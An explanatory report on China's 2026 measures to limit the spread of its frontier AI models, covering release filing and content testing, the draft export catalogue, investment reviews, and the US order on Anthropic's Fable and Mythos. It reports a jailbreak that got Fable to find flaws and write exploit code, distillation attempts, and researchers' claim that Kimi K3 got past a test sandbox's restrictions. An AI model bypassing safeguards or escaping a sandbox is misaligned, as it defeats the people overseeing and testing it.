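# China's proposed limits on the spread of its advanced AI models: release review, export controls and foreign investment rules

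## How Chinese AI models reach users abroad, and who in China can limit them

China limits the spread of its advanced AI models through a set of measures that let the state decide what may leave the country and on what terms. The measures cover reviewing a model before its developer releases it, requiring a licence to export the technology, and stopping foreigners from buying the company that built it. At the end of 2026, the investment rules were in force. The export controls on large models were still a draft, but exporters had to register their exports in the meantime. A special review for the strongest models was still a proposal from legal scholars.

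The measures concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Chinese frontier models have spread widely abroad since the start-up DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, mostly because they are cheap and keep improving, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Openness also helped. Companies chasing the American leaders published their models, giving up revenue in exchange for trust and worldwide adoption, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. How Beijing's limits affect that exchange depends on what exactly the companies release.

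### What the foreign user receives

A large AI model is a long list of numbers. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. They call the finished numbers weights, and they usually state a model's size as its number of parameters, which is roughly the number of weights. The largest Chinese models have a little over two trillion parameters. At one byte each, these make a file of about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Copying the file costs almost nothing compared with training the model, and the copy works as well as the original. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and retrain it for other purposes without asking permission.

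Most users reach a model through an app or a website, or through software that sends requests to the developer's servers over an API (application programming interface). They receive only the model's answers, not its weights, so the developer can cut off one customer, one country or everybody the same day. In June 2026 the US government ordered that foreign nationals have no access to the most advanced models from Anthropic, an American developer. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all users worldwide, according to The Straits Times.

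Offering a model only through an API keeps the model file in China but does less to keep the model's knowledge there. A competitor can collect a strong model's answers and train its own model on them, a method known as distillation. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 it had disrupted unauthorised distillation attempts, which it attributed to several Chinese developers. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic named, had told Chinese media that its latest model improved because of a new architecture and denied that distillation explained the gains. A Chinese company that sells API access to foreigners also risks having its own model distilled.

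A developer can also place its model in a data centre abroad. Z.ai, for example, offers its models on Amazon Web Services, the American cloud platform, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Customers notice little difference from an ordinary API, but the weights are stored outside China, and the developer's control over them depends on who runs the servers. If the Chinese company runs them, it can delete the weights at any time. If a foreign host runs them, the developer can end the contract but must trust the host to delete its copy. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) makes a similar distinction. In its answers to reporters, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it cites deployment on a company's own overseas cloud as a case where the risk is relatively controllable.

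Under a private licence, the customer receives the model's weights and runs it on its own hardware, within the contract's limits. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives the example of a company that trains a model in China on sensitive data and then delivers the weights to a client abroad. The model leaves the country even though the data it learned from does not. The developer can later terminate the licence and sue, but it cannot access the client's machines to delete the weights, and it may never find out if the client has made a second copy. Developers also ship small models that run directly on a phone or laptop, which also puts the weights on someone else's device, although models that small are rarely anywhere near the frontier.

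Open release gives users abroad the most access to a model. The developer posts the weights on a public site and anyone may download them, which makes the system an open-weight model. It is often called "open source", but the term is imprecise because the training data, the pipelines that prepare the data and the training code normally stay private, as ChinaTalk points out. The licence may also restrict how people use the weights. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights do not necessarily carry an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute. For control, though, the licence matters less than the fact that nobody can recall an open release. The developer can take the page down, but copies already downloaded keep working, and foreign cloud companies can go on hosting them. A government that regrets a release can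 therefore restrict only later models. Two of Reuters's sources on the July 2026 talks between officials and developers said that any restrictions might cover future models only.

Besides sharing model files, researchers can publish their methods, engineers can take their know-how abroad, and a foreign buyer can acquire a whole company, including its weights, code and staff. Because such acquisitions transfer AI technology, this report covers investment rules as well as export controls.

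### The developers and what they publish

Six companies matter most, and most of them publish weights. Shivam counts DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai among the important suppliers of open-weight models, together with the Qwen family from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group. DeepSeek's R1 started the wave of open-weight releases. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, including its recent flagship, Kimi K3. Z.ai, which many reports still call Zhipu, makes the GLM series. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that anyone could download the GLM-5.3 weights in October 2026. MiniMax, another start-up, uses both open release and private licences. It said in October that it had registered the two kinds of export with MOFCOM for some recent and forthcoming models, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

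Alibaba, Z.ai and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) each have both closed and open-weight models, according to Reuters. ByteDance's Doubao, which along with Qwen is among the most widely used models in China, reaches people chiefly as an app and a paid service. A company can publish one model to attract developers and keep a stronger one on its own servers to earn money from. Nothing obliges it to make the same choice with its next release, so the companies publishing weights in late 2026 may not continue to do so. Model size may also limit who can use published weights. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to Bloomberg. Even if it published those weights, few users outside large companies and cloud providers would have the machines to run them.

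Reuters wrote in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to the leading US models at a fraction of the cost, and Bloomberg saw significant progress in Chinese models over the summer. Those are reporters' judgements, and a low price can make a model look better than it is. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is a more objective measure. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put the Chinese models with the most training compute at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model had an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, five times that amount.

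Training compute measures resources rather than performance, and it probably makes the Chinese models look weaker than they are. Many of them use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network works on any given task. Such a model needs less compute to train than a conventional one with the same number of parameters, and Chinese developers like the design because they are short of chips. The gap in resources therefore seems large and the gap in what users notice smaller, but neither shows how many months behind the Chinese models are.

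The shortage of chips may also determine whether the gap grows. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on such centres than other Chinese developers, who combine Nvidia chips with domestic ones. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, was running late, and one source thought the new rule could push it into 2027. These forecasts come from interested or anonymous people, but the mechanism seems plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that action against distillation would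 slow the smaller updates first, because those depend on refining an existing model, while losing computing power would disrupt the large training runs behind a flagship.

### Who controls what in Beijing

No single body decides whether a model may go abroad. The powers divide roughly like this:

- MOFCOM runs technology export controls, including the licences and, since October 2026, the interim register.
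- The Ministry of Science and Technology issues the list of controlled technologies jointly with MOFCOM.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, leads security reviews of foreign investment, and in April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registers generative AI services that companies offer to the public in China.
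- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the software, electronics and telecommunications industries.

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export lists the technologies that companies may not export at all and those they need a licence to export. Companies may export any other technology freely, but must register the contract. The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001, and for most of that time it had little to do with AI. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) covers the July 2025 revision, which dropped controls on traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added some on battery materials, lithium and gallium. The one earlier change involving software came in 2020, when the ministries added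 algorithms after Washington had threatened to ban TikTok if it did not sell its American business, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times.

The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and a set of regulations on technology trade, which are separate from China's controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). China's cabinet, the State Council, issued provisions on outbound investment that also apply the catalogue to technology a Chinese company moves abroad as part of an investment, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. The provisions require companies in sensitive sectors to get approval before transferring staff across the border, The Jerusalem Post reported.

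The ministries also work together in practice. MOFCOM led the talks with developers in the summer of 2026, and NDRC officials attended. MOFCOM says that it and the science ministry assessed the October draft, Announcement 48, with the regulators of the industries concerned and heard from the main companies before publishing it.

### Timeline, January 2025 to November 2026

News coverage has tended to confuse registration with permission. In October, a social media account with ties to state television wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration. Bloomberg's report on this ran in The Business Times under a headline that presented it as approval, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that the interim register and the export licence are separate systems, and that the licences proposed in the draft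 do not bind anyone yet. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) was still describing the catalogue changes as a proposal as late as 3 December.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Model release, no new rule |
| 15 July 2025 | MOFCOM and the science ministry revise the catalogue, with additions on battery materials, lithium and gallium | In force |
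| April 2026 | The NDRC orders Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus | In force, for that deal |
| May 2026 | Chinese legal experts suggest a tiered system for open-source AI, with the strictest limits on the most sensitive frontier models | Experts' proposal only |
| 1 July 2026 | The State Council's provisions on outbound investment take effect | In force |
| 8 July 2026 | Reuters reveals talks between officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on limiting foreign access to top models | Only reported, from unnamed sources |
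| 16 October 2026 | Announcement 48 proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI | Drafted |
| 16 October 2026 | Exporters of the 40 listed technologies must begin to register certain exports beforehand | In force until the revised catalogue takes effect |
| 22–23 October 2026 | The state-linked account says that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered | Reported; MiniMax confirms its own registration |
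| 15 November 2026 | The period for public comment on Announcement 48 closes | Catalogue changes still in draft |

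## Why Beijing began to consider limits in 2026

A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 8 July 2026 gave the first sign that officials, and not only legal scholars, were considering limits. Over the previous month, MOFCOM had met large technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, with NDRC officials present. They discussed whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some unreleased ones.

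Reuters based its report on three unnamed people who knew of the talks and were not free to speak to the press. Two of them said that limits on the strongest models, both closed and more open, had been discussed. Only one said that officials had talked of making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and only that person mentioned possible new rules on who may fund AI start-ups. Two said that the scope was still under discussion. Reuters could not learn how the restrictions might work or whether they would take effect, and neither the government bodies nor the companies answered its questions.

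The claim with two sources now looks solid, because Announcement 48 proposes licences for the strongest models and MOFCOM says it heard from the main companies beforehand. The two ideas with a single source, a new offence and a funding rule, are harder to judge. An export catalogue would not normally include either, so their absence from Announcement 48 is weak evidence that officials dropped them.

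Beijing was also trying to keep its AI companies and technology at home before Washington acted in June. In April it ordered that Meta's purchase of Manus, worth about US$2 billion, be unwound. Reuters's sources said that the authorities had opened investigations in 2026 into whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law. But the talks about the models themselves took place in roughly the same weeks as an American order that cut foreigners off from two of the strongest models in the world.

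### The American order on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against attack. It offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public. Three days later the US government put both models under export controls. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what followed.

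The order took effect immediately and barred access by foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad. Fortune (2026) reported that it also applied to Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. As part of the worldwide shutdown that followed, Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access in all regions, according to LBC (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic said the government had not told it exactly what the security concern was, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

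The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The allegation, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), was that the technique gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic disagreed. In its own tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, Washington was withholding from foreigners a capability that a Chinese model already had.

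On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some approved American organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, withdrew the controls on both models, so neither needed an export licence any longer, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed further partners with the government, including some abroad. Some coverage therefore omits that the controls on Mythos were also lifted.

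The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch. By early July, Washington had intervened in releases by two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, within a month.

Chinese trade officials were following this, and on 6 July Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre listed the withdrawal of the Anthropic controls among the week's main trade measures. But none of the people Reuters quoted said that the order had prompted the Chinese talks. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, comes closest to making that connection in KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), where he says the October proposal can be seen as a response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements on AI and other key technologies.

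Beijing may have learned from the American order in June, but its proposal works differently. The order stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models, which were closed. MOFCOM proposes to license the transfer of the technology, above all the weights, and says it would leave foreigners free to use the same models over an API.

### The fear of Mythos

Two of Reuters's sources said the authorities were deeply concerned that Mythos, an American model, could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests.

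A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as read files or take over the machine. Vulnerabilities are most useful to an attacker when the owner has not yet found them. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If so, anyone with the model can search an opponent's software for unknown vulnerabilities and repair their own software. In the summer of 2026, approved American organisations could use it for both purposes, while Chinese defenders had no access to it.

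State media voiced similar worries in public, as did Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity firm 360, who argued that China needed its own Mythos. Zhou stands to profit from such worries because he sells security to government agencies and businesses, but he was not the only one to raise them.

The fear alone does not explain why China should limit its own models, since keeping Kimi K3 at home does not fix flaws in Chinese servers. Officials may expect a Chinese model to reach the level of Mythos before long and want the rules ready by then. Or they may fear what foreigners could do to China with Chinese models, which is close to the reason MOFCOM gave in October.

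### The reasons MOFCOM gave in October

In its answers to reporters, in IT之家, MOFCOM begins its case on AI with misuse. The spokesperson gave the example of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and keep changing it so that defences fail to recognise it. Attackers could use it against critical information infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, and in the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities" it could endanger China and others. The ministry also wants to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and says China wants to work with other countries to prevent the spread of dangerous AI technology and the loss of control over it. It adds that every major economy has some export controls in these fields and that China has consulted the usual practice abroad.

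The risk of misuse explains part of the list well. The ministries would ban exports of the malicious-code technology and require a licence for AI that helps find vulnerabilities, which defenders need as much as attackers do. Misuse is a poor explanation for the other items, such as a method for designing memory chips, which has no obvious use in attacking a power grid.

The draft has less to do with human control. The most relevant items are those on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list the abilities the ministries looked at, which include planning without supervision, operating other software and working with other agents. It is reasonable to worry about these abilities if the fear is that a system escapes its operators, but a licence only determines who receives such an agent and does not change how it behaves, in China or elsewhere.

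The appeal to international practice is partly right. ChinaTalk points out that the draft's threshold for training compute, 10²⁶ FLOP, is the same one the Biden administration used in a 2023 executive order and again in a January 2025 export rule. Washington rescinded the export rule in May 2025, but a Californian law, SB 53, still uses the threshold.

MOFCOM also describes the revision as routine work that targets no country. Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, published a similar defence by a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He calls export control a sovereign right and says the danger lies in uncontrolled proliferation. He accuses foreign media of dwelling on the word "controls" and ignoring how much stays open. He is right that much stays open, since MOFCOM says most AI technology will remain free to export. The claim that the revision is routine is less convincing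 because, according to ChinaTalk, the ministries had never before announced an interim register along with a draft. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, quoted by Bloomberg in The Straits Times, also thinks the revision is more than routine maintenance.

### What outside analysts think Beijing wants

Analysts outside the government have offered four main explanations: Beijing wants to protect intellectual property, gain bargaining power, guard state security, or collect information before it decides. Most of these analysts hold more than one of these views, but each explanation leads to different expectations about what the draft should cover and what it should allow.

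ChinaTalk argues that the controls on frontier models, AI chips, memory chips and computing clusters are mainly meant to protect intellectual property by keeping valuable know-how in Chinese hands. The ministries also propose to control source code, model designs, techniques for faster training and saved intermediate versions, which an open-weight release leaves private and a competitor would need to build the next model. The exemptions for API access and published methods fit this reading, because API customers never see how the model works inside and published methods are no longer secret.

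MOFCOM says it will take technologies off the list in future revisions once they are no longer advanced, which supports this reading. Outdated secrets are worth little, so a ministry trying to protect valuable ones would have reason to remove them. If it were worried about misuse, it would need to consider whether the technology was still dangerous.

Open release is difficult to reconcile with protecting intellectual property. A company that publishes its weights gives them free to every competitor in the world, and MOFCOM proposes to allow this under an automatic licence. MOFCOM also exempts API access entirely, although competitors can use it for distillation. If Beijing wants to protect intellectual property, it seems to want to protect only what companies choose to keep to themselves.

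In *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, published in The Indian Express, a fellow of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that Beijing wants bargaining power. The fellow writes that almost nothing changes for exporters today, but Beijing gains the means to watch, slow or stop the flow of AI technology whenever it likes. The criteria are so numerous and broad that they would cover almost any Chinese frontier model. Several of the listed technologies, such as advanced chip packaging and clusters of 10,000 AI chips, carry no risk of misuse but are worth a lot of money. The treatment of API access is also what a state seeking leverage would choose, because foreigners who use a model as a service continue to depend on the Chinese provider, while those who hold the weights do not.

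The catalogue's history also supports this. According to ChinaTalk, in recent years it has listed technologies in which China's dominance gives it power over others, mostly the processing of rare earths, magnets and battery materials. Wendy Cutler, a trade specialist quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), also sees the draft as a tool for steering how much China exports and to whom, and notes that it came during a trade truce.

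The clearest example of such steering in October 2026 concerned tunnel-boring machines. A second ChinaTalk (2026) article describes how China slowed customs clearance for machines bound for India after border clashes in 2020 and 2021. Three days after the AI draft, MOFCOM announced controls on these machines that are strictest for countries and regions "that have disputes with China", which makes the motive clear. The thresholds for AI models contain nothing comparable. They depend on the technology, and the main concession to particular countries is a promise of easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Licensing officials could still treat destinations differently without a written rule.

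Leverage also works only on buyers who have no alternative. A foreign company that loses access to the next Chinese model can keep running the one it downloaded last year, or pay more for an American one. AI models therefore give Beijing much less leverage than rare earths do, though after the events of June a foreign buyer might hesitate to count on the Americans either. The Takshashila fellow's argument has a further weakness: it is very hard to disprove. Both a strict rule and a generous exemption would count as evidence of leverage, because Beijing could withdraw the exemption later. Any licensing system lets the state tighten controls later, whatever the reason for creating it.

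State security explains the outright bans better than either of these. Akin lists the AI exports that the ministries would forbid: models trained on core data (the most sensitive legal class), agents built for settings such as defence or core government systems, the malicious-code technology, and certain systems for telling genuine media from AI forgeries. There is good reason to keep forgery detectors secret, because anyone who has one can test forgeries against it until one gets through. If the worry were commercial, one would expect the bans to depend on a model's size or ranking, but none does. MOFCOM's assurance about API access covers only models in the restricted class, so companies may not be allowed to offer foreigners a model trained on core data as a service.

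ChinaTalk also attributes the controls on training data, and a surprising entry on China's minority languages, to state security. That explanation does not cover the restricted technologies, which include the commercially valuable items, and it does not easily explain the 12 solar technologies in the same announcement. MOFCOM says that solar power has growing uses in space and defence, which is true, but the same reasoning would justify controlling many other technologies.

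The last explanation concerns the interim register more than the list. ChinaTalk thinks that Beijing is collecting better data so that it can decide later what to license. MOFCOM says nearly the same, that it wants to learn what demand there is for exporting these technologies, manage them better and prevent potential risks. The details requested on the form suggest that the regulator does not yet fully know how AI models leave the country. The form has fields for the recipient, the user and the end use, and another for exports without a contract. ChinaTalk suspects that this last field is for open releases and for code that a company shares within its own group.

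Of the four explanations, this one is the best supported for the register, because the ministry's own words and the form both support it. It cannot explain why the ministries chose these 40 technologies, or why they already propose to ban 14 of them. It is also compatible with the other motives. A list of who receives Chinese AI technology, and for what, would be as useful to an official looking for pressure points as to one who wants to protect trade secrets.

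The evidence distinguishes between possible motives for some parts of the draft but not for others. One part covers software that lets chips from different makers work together on one training run. The Takshashila fellow calls this software China's way round the American chip controls, because it allows a developer to combine Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend. It would give Beijing little leverage in negotiations, since foreigners who can buy all the Nvidia chips they want have little use for it. Beijing could want to keep it at home because it is valuable know-how, or because the country's computing supply depends on it, and the text of the draft fits both motives. Chinese officials may not see a difference between the two. ChinaTalk quotes Xi Jinping telling a study session in 2020 that the protection of intellectual property bears on national security.

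MOFCOM's licensing decisions would be better evidence of Beijing's motives than the wording. Refusals based on the buyer's country would suggest that Beijing wants leverage, while refusals based on the technology, regardless of the buyer, would suggest a concern with secrecy or security. If the final catalogue differs from the draft in ways that match what companies registered, that would support the idea that Beijing was still undecided in October.

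## Review before release: the existing system and what a frontier review would add

China already requires companies to complete a state procedure before offering AI services to the public. The internet regulator, the CAC, has run it since August 2023, and 1,245 services had completed it by 31 October 2026. The procedure exists mainly to control the content chatbots give people in China. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, a frontier review would need to establish what anyone could use the model to do.

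### Which services must file, and how

Seven Chinese central government agencies jointly issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures cover companies that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company must assess the security of its service and file with the CAC if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, and in practice it seems to cover most public products. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, lists chatbots, translation tools, coding assistants, AI search and functions built into cars among the services that must file. A tool that only a company's own employees use is generally exempt.

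A company has to file if it developed the model, fine-tuned it (trained it further for its own purposes) or runs it independently. If its app only calls a model that another company has already filed, it completes a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office. A company that has to file must file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

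The measures do not list the documents a company must submit, but the national standard that supports the procedure indicates what evidence it should have ready: records of its checks on training data, its instructions to data labellers, its lists of forbidden keywords, and its test questions and results. Officials who inspect a service can also require the company to explain where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and to give them technical help.

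In practice, companies treat filing as permission, although the word suggests a notification and the measures set no deadline for the authorities and give them no explicit power to refuse. In 2023 companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters. Launching without filing is also risky. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a national campaign in 2025 whose first phase targeted unfiled models, among other things. In Shanghai alone, platforms had taken down more than 2,700 offending AI agents by that June.

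Beijing's city government said in February 2026 that filing there now took two months on average (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Developers in the city had filed 216 large models by then, more than anywhere else in China, and officials were giving companies one-to-one guidance. Beijing competes with other cities for AI companies, so it has a reason to advertise a quick procedure, and difficult cases may take longer than the average.

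The system has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had 64 services on its list in December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest totals, 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions. These totals do not count models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October, a little over two a day. At that rate, officials can check that a company has done its paperwork and perhaps repeat some of its tests, but they can hardly study every model in depth.

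### What the tests measure

The tests come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its code, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended, but it was written partly for use in filing, so a company that wants to file has little reason to ignore it.

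The developer has to build three banks of questions, update them at least once a month and test the model on a random sample from each.

| What the test checks | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answers are free of the listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90 per cent are |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at least 95 per cent |
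| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses no more than 5 per cent |

In the first test, people judge one sample of the model's answers and software judges another, and the model must reach 90 per cent in both. The developer tests the answers before any filter has altered them.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to spreading pornography or false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. The other three groups cover commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as their privacy, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive uses like medicine. The main question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups but only 20 on each of the rest, so the emphasis is on politics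 and social order.

The limit on refusals is sensible because without it, a company could pass the review by building a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the developer has to train it to give acceptable answers, which is harder than training it to refuse.

The rules also cover earlier stages. A developer may not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of the material it samples is illegal or "unhealthy". It must also audit its software for security flaws and check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make it misbehave. These checks matter for safety, but they cover flaws in the model and its software rather than how a model without such flaws could help an attacker.

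Developers do much of this work themselves, and some of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud unit and MiniMax, helped draft the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation of the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, because competition is fierce and developers update their models quickly.

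### Open weights and users abroad

A developer that serves only people outside mainland China does not have to file, so a Chinese company can sell API access in Singapore or Brazil without the CAC reviewing the model. Under Article 2, the measures cover only services for the mainland public and exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, by Zou and Zhang, also describes the measures as aimed at the risks of public-facing services.

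The text is less clear about a developer that only publishes weights, because it never mentions weights or downloads. The more natural reading is that this developer does not have to file either. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide a generative AI service, "including providing generative AI services through programmable interfaces and other means", and someone who only posts a file generates no content for anyone. The national standard likewise defines providers by the interfaces they offer. An official could argue that a public download is one of the "other means", since people in mainland China can download the file too. That argument would be a stretch, and the CAC does not appear to have made it.

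On this reading, a developer in Hangzhou that only posts a new model for anyone to download has no obligations to the CAC. If a start-up in Shenzhen runs the model behind a public chatbot, the start-up has to file, and an app that calls the start-up's service has to register. A factory that uses the model internally doesn't have to do either, and neither does an American cloud company that offers it to customers in the United States. The CAC might keep the chatbot off the Chinese market, but by then people all over the world would have the model's weights.

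The large developers deal with the CAC because they also run public services in China. DeepSeek was already among the 346 filed services in March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The CAC has so much power over these companies' home market that it can probably also persuade them to delay releasing a model for download. But this pressure would be informal, and it would work poorly on a laboratory with no Chinese customers.

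The existing system can also cover models that run on the user's own device. In July 2026 the CAC announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*. Under the national standard, the provider of such a service must activate it through official channels, screen its answers against keyword lists, keep logs and send out security updates. A phone maker can do this because it controls the software on the phone, but a developer that has posted its model's weights has no such control over the copies.

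The interim export register that MOFCOM opened in October can cover an open release, but exporters only report the transfer, and nobody tests the model.

### Content and dangerous capability

Content testing checks whether a model gives unacceptable answers, while testing for dangerous capabilities measures how much the model could help someone who wants to do harm, or how much harm it could do with nobody in charge of it. The methods have little in common. For cyberattacks, testers give the model hacking tools and a practice network and see how far it gets. For biological weapons, specialists check whether it can guide non-experts through the steps where they normally fail. For loss of human control, testers place an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) and watch whether it tries to get out, copy itself or hide what it is doing.

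None of these is among the 31 risks. The list includes only the promotion of terrorism, not terrorism more broadly. A question about writing malware would probably come under national security or other illegal content, and the tester would then record whether the model answered, without checking whether the malware worked.

A model can do well on the content tests and still be dangerous. A model that refuses all 300 of the sampled questions it should refuse passes with a perfect score, even if a few days of retraining would make it good at hacking. The refusals offer some protection while the developer keeps the weights private, but much less once anyone can download the weights and train the refusals away.

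The pass marks would also be wrong for this purpose. A model that breaks into a network only one time in ten is still very useful to an attacker, who can keep trying, whereas a chatbot that gives objectionable answers at that rate is a nuisance.

Requests that can serve both attack and defence are a further problem. Under the standard, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and answer everything else. A request to find mistakes in code looks harmless and usually is, so a model that follows the standard will help. Yet requests much like this were behind the American order on Fable. If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, the CAC's tests would not have alerted Chinese officials to it.

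Kimi K3 is a more worrying case. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) celebrated the model as one that anyone could download. According to Outlook India, researchers later said that it had got past the restrictions of a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters's questions about this. Sandboxes often have mistakes, so one incident does not show that K3 would escape from a well-built one. But a government would want to know about such behaviour before a release, and the CAC's question banks are not designed to find it.

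### What Chinese regulators have announced

Chinese officials have written about these dangers since at least September 2024, when the AI Safety Governance Framework, published under the CAC's guidance, described a scenario in which a future AI obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. A revised version a year later added the risk of a sudden leap in intelligence and the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. In Outlook India's account, though, the framework only describes the danger and offers a principle for dealing with it, which does not give developers a specific test to pass.

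The policy on AI agents goes further. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour by their agents. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would be the world's first, according to Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore. On 1 September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. If the mandatory standard includes a test for this behaviour, it will be China's closest equivalent to a capability test with legal force.

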